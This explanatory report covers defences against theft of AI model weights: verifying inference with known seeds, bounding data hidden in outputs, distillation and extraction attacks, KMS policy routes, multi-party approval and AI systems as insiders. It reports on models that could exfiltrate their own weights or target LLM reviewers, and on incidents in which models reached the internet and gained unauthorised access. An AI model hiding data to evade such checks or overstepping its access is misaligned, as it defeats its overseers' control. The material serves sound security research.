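Anthropic was still using the controls in February 2026, when it listed them in a risk report among its safeguards against a misaligned Claude Opus 4.6. The company expected them to make it harder for the model to send out its own weights, and to make employees watching for jobs with unusual outbound traffic more likely to catch an attempt. It did not think any one of its safeguards gave very strong assurance alone.

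### Recomputing answers with a known seed

A serving runtime picks tokens using random numbers, which a formula generates from a starting value called the seed. Given the same seed, model and text, the runtime should pick the same token again. Somebody who knows the seed can therefore check whether the runtime picked the token it should have, or a different one that suited an attacker.

Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, turned this into a defence. It works as follows:

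1. The API server records each request and answer, along with the seed and the exact versions of the model and code.
2. An isolated verification server selects some of the records at random and runs a trusted copy of the model over them.
3. For each token in an answer, the verification server estimates how likely an honest runtime would have been to produce it with that seed.
4. Security staff investigate answers with too many unlikely tokens.

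Verification typically has three to ten times the throughput of generation, because the verifier already has the whole answer and can process every position at once. The verifier compares each token given the preceding text that the customer received, so a harmless difference early in an answer does not invalidate the comparison of later tokens.

Harmless differences occur because computers round numbers. Suppose a machine keeps only three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 plus 8 rounds to 1,010. GPUs round much more finely, but the order of addition can still change the result. That order depends on the GPU program and on the size of the batch, which changes with the number of customers. Reusing stored results for earlier text can also change the order. Some models send each token through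 only a few of their parts, and a tiny rounding difference can change which parts are used.

These rounding differences rarely change the chosen token. In experiments by Rinberg and colleagues, they left the next token undetermined at only about 2 percent of positions. An attacker who wants to avoid detection has to hide data within that legitimate variation.

### A bound on hidden data

Rinberg and colleagues describe weight theft as a game between an attacker and a checker, called the warden. The attacker has one program inside the data centre and another outside, and can coordinate them in advance. The inside program receives n random bits, which represent the compressed weights, and sends an answer of ℓ tokens, which the warden may reject. The attacker wins if the warden accepts the answer and the outside program then recovers all n bits.

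The simplest bound comes from counting. Suppose the warden accepts an answer only if its probability, given the seed, is at least 2^(−ℓτ), where τ is a threshold in bits per token. Probabilities add up to at most 1, so no more than 2^(ℓτ) answers can pass. To convey n bits with certainty, the attacker needs at least 2ⁿ different answers, and therefore

ℓ ≥ n / τ.

The 1 TB model has n = 8 × 10¹² bits. With a threshold of 0.1 bits per token, an attacker would need at least 80 trillion tokens. A service that sends 1 TB a day at four bytes per token produces 250 billion tokens a day, so the theft would take 320 days even if the attacker controlled every answer.

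This bound holds even if the outside program knows the seed. If it does not, the attacker should be able to send less. Under a simplified model in which 2 percent of positions allow two tokens and all others allow one, the limit is roughly 0.02 bits per token. Rinberg and colleagues caution that real positions may not fit this model.

They also measured how much an attacker could send. They took 500 prompts from a public collection of conversations and generated answers of up to 500 tokens with four open models of 3 to 30 billion parameters, two from Meta's Llama family and two from Alibaba's Qwen family. For each position, they counted the tokens that the verifier would accept. If it would accept four, an attacker could convey at most two bits there, because log₂ 4 = 2.

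The first version of the scoring method gave about 0.1 percent of honest tokens the worst possible score, so Rinberg and colleagues added a second test that checks whether the token was among the model's highest-scoring choices at that position. They class an unlikely token as suspicious if it is among the top eight and as dangerous if it is not. A suspicious token can carry at most three bits.

With the 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, the method limited hidden data to less than 0.5 percent of what the same traffic could otherwise carry, which slows an attacker by a factor of more than 200. At about 1 TB of traffic per day, the minimum time to extract a 1 TB model rises from about one day to more than 200. This assumes the attacker doesn't compress the weights. Compressing them to a quarter of their size would reduce the 200 days to 50.

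The paper gives the false-positive rate for this result as less than 10⁻² in the abstract but as 10⁻² percent in the list of contributions. The first means flagging up to one honest token in 100, and the second one in 10,000. If the owner checked a thousandth of the 250 billion daily tokens, the first rate could produce 2.5 million false alarms a day and the second 25,000. Both are too many to review one by one, so the owner has to combine the scores by customer, machine or period. Rinberg and colleagues leave open how to do this, because the right grouping depends on how an attacker spreads the data.

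### What the check depends on

The 200-fold slowdown was measured on ordinary conversations, but an attacker may choose the prompts. Some prompts may leave more positions undetermined, and Rinberg and colleagues call it an open question how many an attacker could find. The mathematical bound for a given threshold still holds, but an owner who relaxed the threshold to avoid false alarms on such prompts would let more data through. The largest model tested also has only 3 percent as many parameters as the running example.

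Speculative decoding may increase the leakage, because some versions accept any proposed token that is likely enough, so more tokens count as honest.

The scheme also needs several parts of the system to be beyond the attacker's control:

- The verification server has to run its code correctly.
- The log has to contain every answer that leaves, exactly as it left.
- The attacker must not know which records the server will check.
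- The seed has to come from a trusted source, and the attacker must not be able to retry until a convenient one appears.
- No hidden information may leave by other means, such as the timing of the answers.

Some services let customers choose the seed, which conflicts with the fourth condition. The paper's general threat model allows outsiders to do this, but its list of trust assumptions rules it out. A cautious owner would generate the seed at the gateway.

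Verification also creates another copy of the weights, because the verification server must run the model. This copy is easier to defend. The server does not need to be fast, so its code can stay simple, and it can run apart from the rest of the network. Its only necessary output is a verdict on each record. A server that checks a million answers a day, at one bit per verdict, needs to send only 125 kilobytes a day, so the owner can set a very low outbound limit.

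Checking a sample of answers after they are sent can detect a theft but cannot prevent one. If 1 percent of answers contain hidden data, a random sample of 460 has a 99 percent chance of including at least one of them. A sample of 12,460 has the same chance of including at least 100. Both samples are small for a large service, but an attacker who does not mind being caught could send data at the full rate the bandwidth limit allows until somebody intervenes. That limit determines how long stealing the weights would take. An owner who wants to prevent theft can hold each answer until it passes the check, but this adds a delay and requires checking every answer.

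Rinberg and colleagues also point out that the same check finds ordinary software faults, because a misconfigured server produces unexpected tokens too. This gives a company a reason to install the check before anyone tries to steal the weights. The check is currently a research prototype with public code.

A more exact recomputation would leave less room for hidden data. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* reports that, under certain conditions, engines such as vLLM can give exactly repeatable results without slower settings if the verifier has the right information about the original run. The verifier could then treat any difference as suspicious. The method would still need a complete log and a trustworthy verifier.

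### An interlock between parties who distrust each other

In the scheme above, the owner of the weights trusts its own verification server. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* (ICML 2026) proposes a scheme that tries to avoid requiring either party to trust the other's hardware. It is meant for agreements about the use of AI computing power, where one party (the prover) runs the computers and another (the verifier) wants to know that they do only what the agreement allows.

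All traffic to and from the prover's computers passes through an interlock that belongs to the verifier. The traffic is encrypted, and the interlock records a cryptographic commitment to it, a short value that prevents the prover from later substituting different data. The verifier occasionally picks an output at random, and the prover must then show that a permitted computation on the recorded inputs predicts that output well.

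Unexplained information is whatever the recomputation fails to predict. In the usual measure, a token predicted with probability p leaves −log₂ p bits unexplained, which is one bit at 50 percent and about 0.03 bits at 98 percent. Better predictions therefore leave less capacity for undeclared information. The proposal addresses hidden results of forbidden computations, but the same bound would apply to weights hidden in answers.

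The recomputation must keep the prover's model and data confidential, and the proposal offers three ways to do this. The prover can recompute inside an enclosure that the verifier controls, the verifier can recompute inside an enclosure that the prover controls, or the prover can supply a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a computation was correct without revealing its data. The third would remove the need for an enclosure, but according to Rinberg and colleagues, such proofs take hundreds to thousands of seconds per token for models the size of Llama 2. The design has not yet been built, though the proposal sketches a plan for a prototype.

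A related design deals with signals that recomputation cannot detect. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes taps on every data cable between a cluster of AI computers and the outside world. The taps compute hashes of the traffic, and an auditor can later demand the matching data to check. A gateway device removes information hidden in message timing, the electrical or optical signal, and network packet headers. Passive optical splitters copy the traffic, so neither side has to rely on a processor that the other could have altered.

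Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months, plus fairly cheap parts. Rinberg and colleagues assume that there are no side channels. If the gateway worked, it would ensure this for the cables with taps, but the owner would still have to find every cable and prevent radio signals and the removal of disks.

### Copying what a model does

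Anyone authorised to query a model learns how it behaves on each input they send. With enough answers, a competitor can train another model to produce similar ones, which is called distillation. Developers also use distillation legitimately, to make smaller versions of their own models.

| | Copying the weights | Distillation by a competitor |
|---|---|---|
| What leaves | The weights, or enough information to rebuild them | Ordinary answers |
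| What the competitor gets | The same model, including abilities that the service blocks | A different model that imitates the original on the tasks queried |
| Further work | Little | Training the new model |
| Effect of an outbound limit | Sets a minimum time | Little, unless it also restricts honest customers |
| Effect of recomputing answers | Detects altered answers | None, because the answers are genuine |

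In model extraction, an attacker calculates a model's actual weights from its answers. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues demonstrated this against commercial services in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024). For less than $20, they recovered the last matrix of two older OpenAI models, ada and babbage, up to a mathematical transformation. For the larger GPT-3.5 Turbo, they found the matrix's width and estimated that recovering all of it would cost less than $2,000.

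The attack depended on information about the scores the models gave to possible next tokens. OpenAI and Google both changed their services afterwards to make the attack harder. Carlini and colleagues had suggested defences including adding noise to the scores and refusing requests that both adjust the scores and ask to see them.

The last matrix is a small part of a large model. If the 1 TB model had a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a width of 8,000, the matrix would contain 800 million weights, or 0.08 percent of the total. The result matters mainly because it disproved the assumption that a commercial service reveals a model's behaviour but never any of its weights.

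Concern about distillation has grown in 2026. In February, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million of them to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Google reported in the same month that its Gemini models had received more than 100,000 prompts designed to make them reveal their reasoning. These are the companies' own counts, and Anthropic competes with the firms it accused. The number of exchanges is also weak evidence of how much the imitating models improved.

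A bandwidth limit is the wrong tool here because the answers amount to so little data. At 2 kilobytes per message, the average that Rinberg and colleagues assume in one of their calculations, 16 million answers take up 32 GB. That is about 3 percent of the size of the 1 TB model, and about 3 percent of one day's traffic for a service that sends 1 TB a day.

### Restricting the query permission

Rate limits on each account slow distillation, but an attacker can open more accounts. If 24,000 accounts share 16 million exchanges evenly, each makes fewer than 700. A limit of 100 exchanges a day would have let those accounts finish in a week, and many honest customers would find it too low. To be useful, a limit has to apply to the combined use of all the accounts acting together, so the service has to recognise which accounts those are.

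Verifying the person or company behind each account makes it expensive to create thousands of false accounts and lets the service exclude a customer it has caught. But checks at registration do not establish who uses the account later. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a few contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw to obtain an Anthropic API key and used models outside their assigned work. One of these models was Mythos Preview, so this may be the contractor breach described earlier. The path stayed open for several weeks in early 2026, until Anthropic learned of it from an outside tip and closed it the same day. Nobody took any weights.

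A service can also watch for accounts whose questions follow the same pattern or cover a subject systematically. This reduces customers' privacy, because staff or software have to examine their requests. For their own scheme, Rinberg and colleagues suggest counting suspicious tokens under pseudonyms that change at regular intervals, and looking more closely only when a count passes a set level. A service could count suspected distillation in the same way.

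Less detailed outputs are less useful to an imitator. Withholding scores removes the information that Carlini and colleagues used. Many current models also write out their reasoning before they answer, which is particularly useful for training another model because it contains the steps as well as the result. A service can withhold the reasoning or return a summary. The SL5 draft recommends removing the reasoning to save bandwidth, and also lists a model's outputs among the assets to protect because they could be used for distillation. Without the reasoning, however, customers have more difficulty finding mistakes.

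None of these measures prevents a patient customer from using the answers they paid for to imitate the model. An owner who considers a model too dangerous or too valuable to let others imitate has to restrict who may query it. The mediating layer can enforce that restriction if it can identify who sent each request.

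## Who can change the layer's rules or its code

A company must be able to change its mediating layer, because staff leave, machines need replacing and researchers find flaws in approved software. Whoever makes these changes holds the fifth permission, to administer, and can often use it to gain permission to copy the weights.

### A policy edit that decrypts the weights

Suppose the owner of the 1 TB model keeps the encrypted files in cloud storage and the wrapping key in the cloud provider's key management service (KMS). The KMS policy releases the data key only to approved software in a trusted execution environment (TEE). Pattern Labs and Anthropic consider an attacker who takes over the owner's administrator account. The attacker can see where the encrypted weights are and which key protects them, and can get permission to decrypt them with a simple edit to the policy.

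Pattern Labs and Anthropic conclude that anyone who may edit the KMS policy can technically decrypt the weights. So can anyone who tricks or recruits such a person, infects their workstation or finds a leaked access token. None of them needs to forge an attestation or read the TEE's protected memory, because the KMS correctly applies whatever policy it has.

The table of five permissions lists the operator as not allowed to copy the weights, but that entry is wrong if the operator can edit the KMS policy. To fill in the table correctly, the owner has to find out who can edit the policy, then who can add people to the list of editors. Saltzer and Schroeder warned about this chain. The login system is a link that is easy to miss. An administrator who can reset other employees' logins can act as a policy editor, or as two of them.

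Even if the KMS runs elsewhere, someone still maintains its code, and changing that code can have the same effect as changing the policy.

### Other indirect routes to a copy

| Route | How it leads to the weights | Main countermeasure |
|---|---|---|
| Policy editor | Adds a person or program to those that may decrypt | Approval by several people |
| Login administrator | Takes over the accounts of policy editors | Approval keys that no single administrator can replace |
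| Build system | Puts code that exports the weights into the next approved version | Reproducible builds |
| Signing key | Makes a malicious program look approved | A key split among several holders, public logs |
| Retired software | Can still get the data key, although its flaws are known | Withdrawal of old approvals |
| Debug mode | Lets an operator inspect approved software as it runs | A KMS that refuses debug mode |
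| Copies left from training | Need no key | Destruction, or training inside a TEE |

The build system turns source code into the program that runs in the TEE. An attacker who controls it can add code that runs where the weights are readable, and the KMS will release the key because the owner has approved the result. Small oversights can expose the build system. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite a 2016 conference talk showing that build tools for one kind of TEE were downloaded from the vendor's website over an unencrypted connection, so anyone with enough access to the network could have replaced them.

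Releasing the key to a TEE in debug mode is often a sign of a wider mistake. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that if a KMS does this, someone can probably decrypt the weights outside a TEE as well.

Leftover copies of the weights bypass the layer. Most training happens outside a TEE, so a readable copy exists before anyone encrypts the model for serving. The owner can destroy that copy afterwards, but then can't fall back on it if the keys are lost. Training inside a TEE avoids the problem, but nobody seems to have measured the overhead for a model of this size. Anthropic's *Previous goals*, an archive of its security plans, lists a study of confidential computing across all model research and development as a candidate project in February 2026, but the study was not one of the two projects the company had started by April.

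### Approval by several people

With multi-party approval, a change to the KMS policy would go like this:

1. An administrator proposes the exact text of the new policy.
2. Other approvers read it and sign its hash, each with a key on a hardware device that they carry.
3. The KMS checks that enough different people have signed the same hash, then installs that text and no other.

The KMS itself has to do the third step. If a separate website collects the approvals and then edits the policy through its own administrator account, anyone who controls that account can skip the approvals.

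A calculation with invented numbers shows the trade-off. Suppose an attacker has a 5 percent chance of compromising each of five approvers, and each approver has an 80 percent chance of answering within an hour at night.

| Approvals needed | Chance that the attacker gets enough | Chance that staff get enough within an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 23% | Over 99.9% |
| 2 of 5 | 2.3% | 99.3% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.12% | 94% |

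The second approval makes an attack ten times harder and barely reduces availability. However, the calculation assumes that the approvers are independent, and they rarely are. They may use the same laptop model and login system, and one manager may be able to order all of them to sign. Approvers who see dozens of routine requests a day may also stop reading them. A company can reduce these problems by choosing approvers from different departments and limiting the number of requests.

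### Splitting a key among several holders

Approval rules are software, so someone may find a way to edit them. Splitting the key gives a stronger guarantee, because no single holder has a usable key.

Suppose the key is the number 20 and any two of three people should be able to rebuild it. A computer picks a random slope, say 7, and draws the line y = 20 + 7x. It gives the first person the value at x = 1, which is 27, the second person 34 and the third 41. Any two of these points determine the line, and the line gives the key at x = 0. To require k holders, the computer uses a curve instead:

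f(x) = s + a₁x + a₂x² + … + aₖ₋₁xᵏ⁻¹ (mod p),

where s is the key, the other coefficients are random and p is a large prime number. The remainder after division by p ensures that k − 1 shares reveal nothing about s.

This method is vulnerable when a machine rebuilds the key, because that machine briefly holds all of it. Threshold signatures avoid this by letting each holder compute part of a signature without combining the shares, but they need more complicated code.

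If people have to take part each time, both methods are too slow for a key that the company uses at every model load. They suit rare events, such as signing a new version of the layer or restoring the KMS from a backup. If a company splits a key so that three of five holders must take part, it can still recover the key after losing two holders, but not after losing three.

### Matching the program to its source code

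Requiring several approvals is of little use if the approvers can't tell what they are approving. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend giving every party that relies on the program in the TEE access to its source code. The program is normally not secret, and it must not contain the owner's secrets, because anyone who receives it could extract them. A company may still hesitate to share code that contains its best techniques for fast inference, which is another reason to keep such code out of the layer where possible.

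Reading the source doesn't settle what the built program does. A reproducible build closes that gap:

1. The developer fixes the source code and the exact versions of every tool and library.
2. One party builds the program and publishes it.
3. The other parties build it themselves and compare the results bit by bit.
4. The KMS administrators approve the measurement only if all the results match.

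Every stage must be reproducible, including compiling the program and packaging it for the TEE. This takes engineering work because ordinary tools insert dates or vary the order of files. Each release then has to wait for the slowest party. Where exact reproduction isn't possible, specialists can use analysis tools to compare the program with its source, but this takes skilled work and is more prone to error.

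Matching builds can still share a flaw, such as a leak introduced by a malicious compiler that all parties downloaded. In 1972, Anderson wanted someone to examine compilers or their output because of this risk. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also advise starting from an empty system image and adding only the libraries the program needs, which leaves fewer outside components to check.

A public log helps expose secret approvals. Anyone can add entries to the log, but nobody can remove them unnoticed. The KMS releases the key only to software whose measurement comes with proof that it is in the log. An attacker with a stolen signing key must therefore publish the malicious program's measurement in the log, where the owner can see that it matches no known release. If the log stores a million entries in a tree of hashes, the proof takes about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes.

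This detects the attack only if somebody monitors the log, and the weights may already have been stolen by then. A waiting period between publication and first use would give monitors time to respond, but it would delay urgent fixes by the same amount. The log's operator could also show the KMS one version of the log and everyone else another, so outsiders need to compare signed summaries of what they have seen.

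### Withdrawing old approvals

An attacker can exploit an approved program even after the company stops using it. Suppose the company replaces an image because it contains the vLLM flaw that let attackers take over a server with a malicious video link. If the old measurement remains on the KMS's list, an attacker who controls a host can start the old image, get the data key through the KMS's normal process and then exploit the flaw. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this "Bring Your Own Vulnerable Enclave" and describe such attacks as potentially devastating.

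The safe order is to approve the new image, move every machine to it, and then remove the old image's approval. If each restart takes about nine minutes, a company that restarts 50 of its thousand machines at a time would need about three hours, during which the KMS accepts both images. Removing the old image's approval first avoids this overlap, but any machine that crashes before its update stays down.

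Approvals that expire automatically would protect against staff forgetting to withdraw them, although a missed renewal could stop the service. Restoring an old backup of the KMS may also bring back approvals that the company had withdrawn. Keeping the KMS offline between loads limits how often an attacker can exploit these mistakes, and logging every decryption helps staff notice them.

### Acting in an emergency

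Stopping a model, refusing a key or removing an approval can't reveal the weights, so one person on duty can have the power to do all three. However, this also lets a single disgruntled employee shut down the service. Adding an approval or releasing a key should still require several people, even at night.

When contractors misused an Anthropic API key in early 2026, the company contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it, according to The Next Web. Revoking such access needs no exception to a two-person rule. An emergency that requires new permissions, such as a flaw in the only approved image, is harder to handle. The company could prepare by approving a second image in advance, with fewer features and no known flaws.

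Many organisations have an emergency account that skips the normal approvals. He and Yu had to exclude such accounts from the guarantees of their broker for AI agents. An attacker who can cause a crash can create the emergency that justifies using the account. If a company must have such an account, it can at least split the password between two people, raise an alarm at each use and prevent the account from changing who may decrypt the weights.

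US government guidance has varied on whether to require two approvals in an emergency. Tenable's *AC 3(2)* reproduces a version of the security controls from NIST, the US standards institute. Under that version, organisations do not require two approvals when public or environmental safety needs an immediate response. Under the version in the SL5 draft, they are only asked to consider the risk of delay. Few emergencies in a data centre would require someone to obtain readable weights to protect the public, so the exception is hard to justify for the copy permission.

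### What the SL5 draft requires of people

The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues requires two authorised people for sensitive commands, particularly those involving protected models or their keys. For operations on weights, at least one must be a "custodian", the most thoroughly vetted kind of employee. A company can enforce the two-person rule with split keys or an approval system, but split keys are harder for an administrator to undo. The draft also quotes NIST's advice to rotate the duty, which makes collusion harder.

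Each company decides which commands the two-person rule covers, so it could require two people to approve reading the weights but only one to approve editing the policy. A separate NIST control, reproduced in Cloudaware's *CM-5(4) Access Restrictions for Change*, covers dual approval of changes to chosen components. For a mediating layer, this control is at least as important as the one on access, but the SL5 draft, which is still preliminary, adds no guidance on dual approval of changes.

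The draft requires that all code inside a Weight Enclave be signed and that every program pass testing before it is signed. It also forbids interactive coding there.

The draft sorts all positions into five levels of sensitivity. Employees at every level complete a disclosure form modelled on the US government's form for security clearances. At the two highest levels, investigators also interview the employee and their references. The company repeats the screening every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. Staff at the highest level also accept intensive monitoring and restrictions after they leave.

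Thiergart and colleagues admit that private vetting has inherent limits, because a company can use only sources it can lawfully access. They leave open whether such vetting can be good enough against a leading intelligence service without government help. They also ask whether privacy law in California and Illinois permits the monitoring, and whether it means much for a company's own security officer to certify its buildings.

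### What Anthropic has disclosed about internal access

In 2023, Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security* recommended a design in which nobody has permanent access to critical systems and employees must ask a coworker for temporary access. By May 2025 the company had automated this for its weights. According to Anthropic, an employee who needs access must log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval at that moment. The permission then expires automatically.

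According to the same 2025 report, Anthropic requires signed changes, and in some cases extra reviews, for code repositories that contain weights or security infrastructure. A secure build process checks signatures. These measures cover several of the indirect routes in the table, but Anthropic listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" as unfinished work.

The standard behind the report probably doesn't cover most of the insiders who could change the layer. Anthropic promised protection against "basic" insiders, whom it defined as people without even temporary access to systems that process the weights. Employees who have such access, or can request it, count as "sophisticated" insiders, who were out of scope.

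Outside auditors reviewed the initial design of this programme's controls and suggested improvements. Some of Anthropic's general security certifications also required audits, but such certifications are weak evidence of whether one determined administrator could edit a key policy. *Confidential Inference Systems*, a paper by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, mentions a more specific check in the cloud industry, in which a third party, NCC Group, verified Amazon's claim that its operators have no access to customers' data on its Nitro servers.

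*Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that Anthropic's promise to withstand corporate spies must cover those at Google, Microsoft and Amazon. These companies also run large clouds, so their executives and data-centre managers may have routes of access that a two-person rule inside Anthropic does not cover. The argument is an outside inference from published commitments, not evidence of a breach.

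Anthropic has since rewritten its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it manages serious risks. The new version recommends that the whole industry protect weights against insiders up to and including the chief executive, according to the commentator thezvi in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. The recommendation doesn't commit Anthropic to doing this for its own systems, but it is the right standard for judging a design that lets a manager order both approvers to sign.

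Outside review has also become more formal. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the company's board, the power to request external reviews of its risk reports and to approve the reviewers. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has rules for choosing reviewers and for their access. But assessing the company's argument in a risk report is different from trying to change a KMS policy without permission.

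In October 2026 Anthropic reported that it had built prototypes of isolated working environments, mainly to measure how much they reduce productivity, and that it planned to run inference systems in isolation soon. In May it had been sceptical that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years. It had also built a prototype that checks whether answers in its live service come from a particular set of weights, which could reveal that an insider had modified or replaced a model. A broad programme to harden its internal systems has a target date of July 2027.

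### AI systems that write or approve the code

An AI system that writes a developer's infrastructure code is an insider to the access control layer. It doesn't need access to the weights if it can change the program that controls access to them. In 2025 Anthropic was using Claude to help review routine code changes, especially to less sensitive files. The company wrote in its 2026 roadmap that people increasingly rely on current models to write high-stakes code.

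A two-person rule loses much of its value if the same model writes and reviews a change. Two copies of one model have the same weights, so a misaligned aim or a blind spot in one is probably in the other. Outsiders may also be able to influence the reviewer. Thiergart and colleagues warn of malicious patterns in code that target reviews by language models, and require companies to screen all outside data before it reaches their internal systems. They add that even the best available screening is insufficient against sophisticated attackers.

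The SL5 draft treats misaligned models as a distinct kind of insider threat but has no measures specific to them yet. It expects the defences against states to cover much of the problem. Some of them, such as hardware signing keys, do carry over, because a model can't forge a signature from a key in an engineer's pocket, but background checks and interviews do not.

Anthropic relies partly on monitoring. Its February 2026 risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 lists monitoring of proposed code changes and of internal use of the company's coding tool among its safeguards. By January 2027 the company wants central records of all its critical AI development, with AI systems searching them for worrying behaviour by human and AI insiders. That could catch far more than human readers would, but someone would also have to check the monitoring model, which is itself an insider. According to *Anthropic's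 August 2026 Risk Report* (rud.is, 2026), the company has raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low".

The layer itself can have a stricter rule. Models can point out errors and propose changes, but only people can approve changes, and no model can use the signing key. This is practical if the layer is small. At 200 lines an hour, one person could read 8,700 lines of C, the size of the seL4 kernel, in about 44 hours. Nobody could review a serving runtime this way if AI systems rewrote it every week.

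The rule for changes has to cover settings as well as code, because a boundary can fail if it is misconfigured. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which models reached the internet through a misconfigured test environment and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems.
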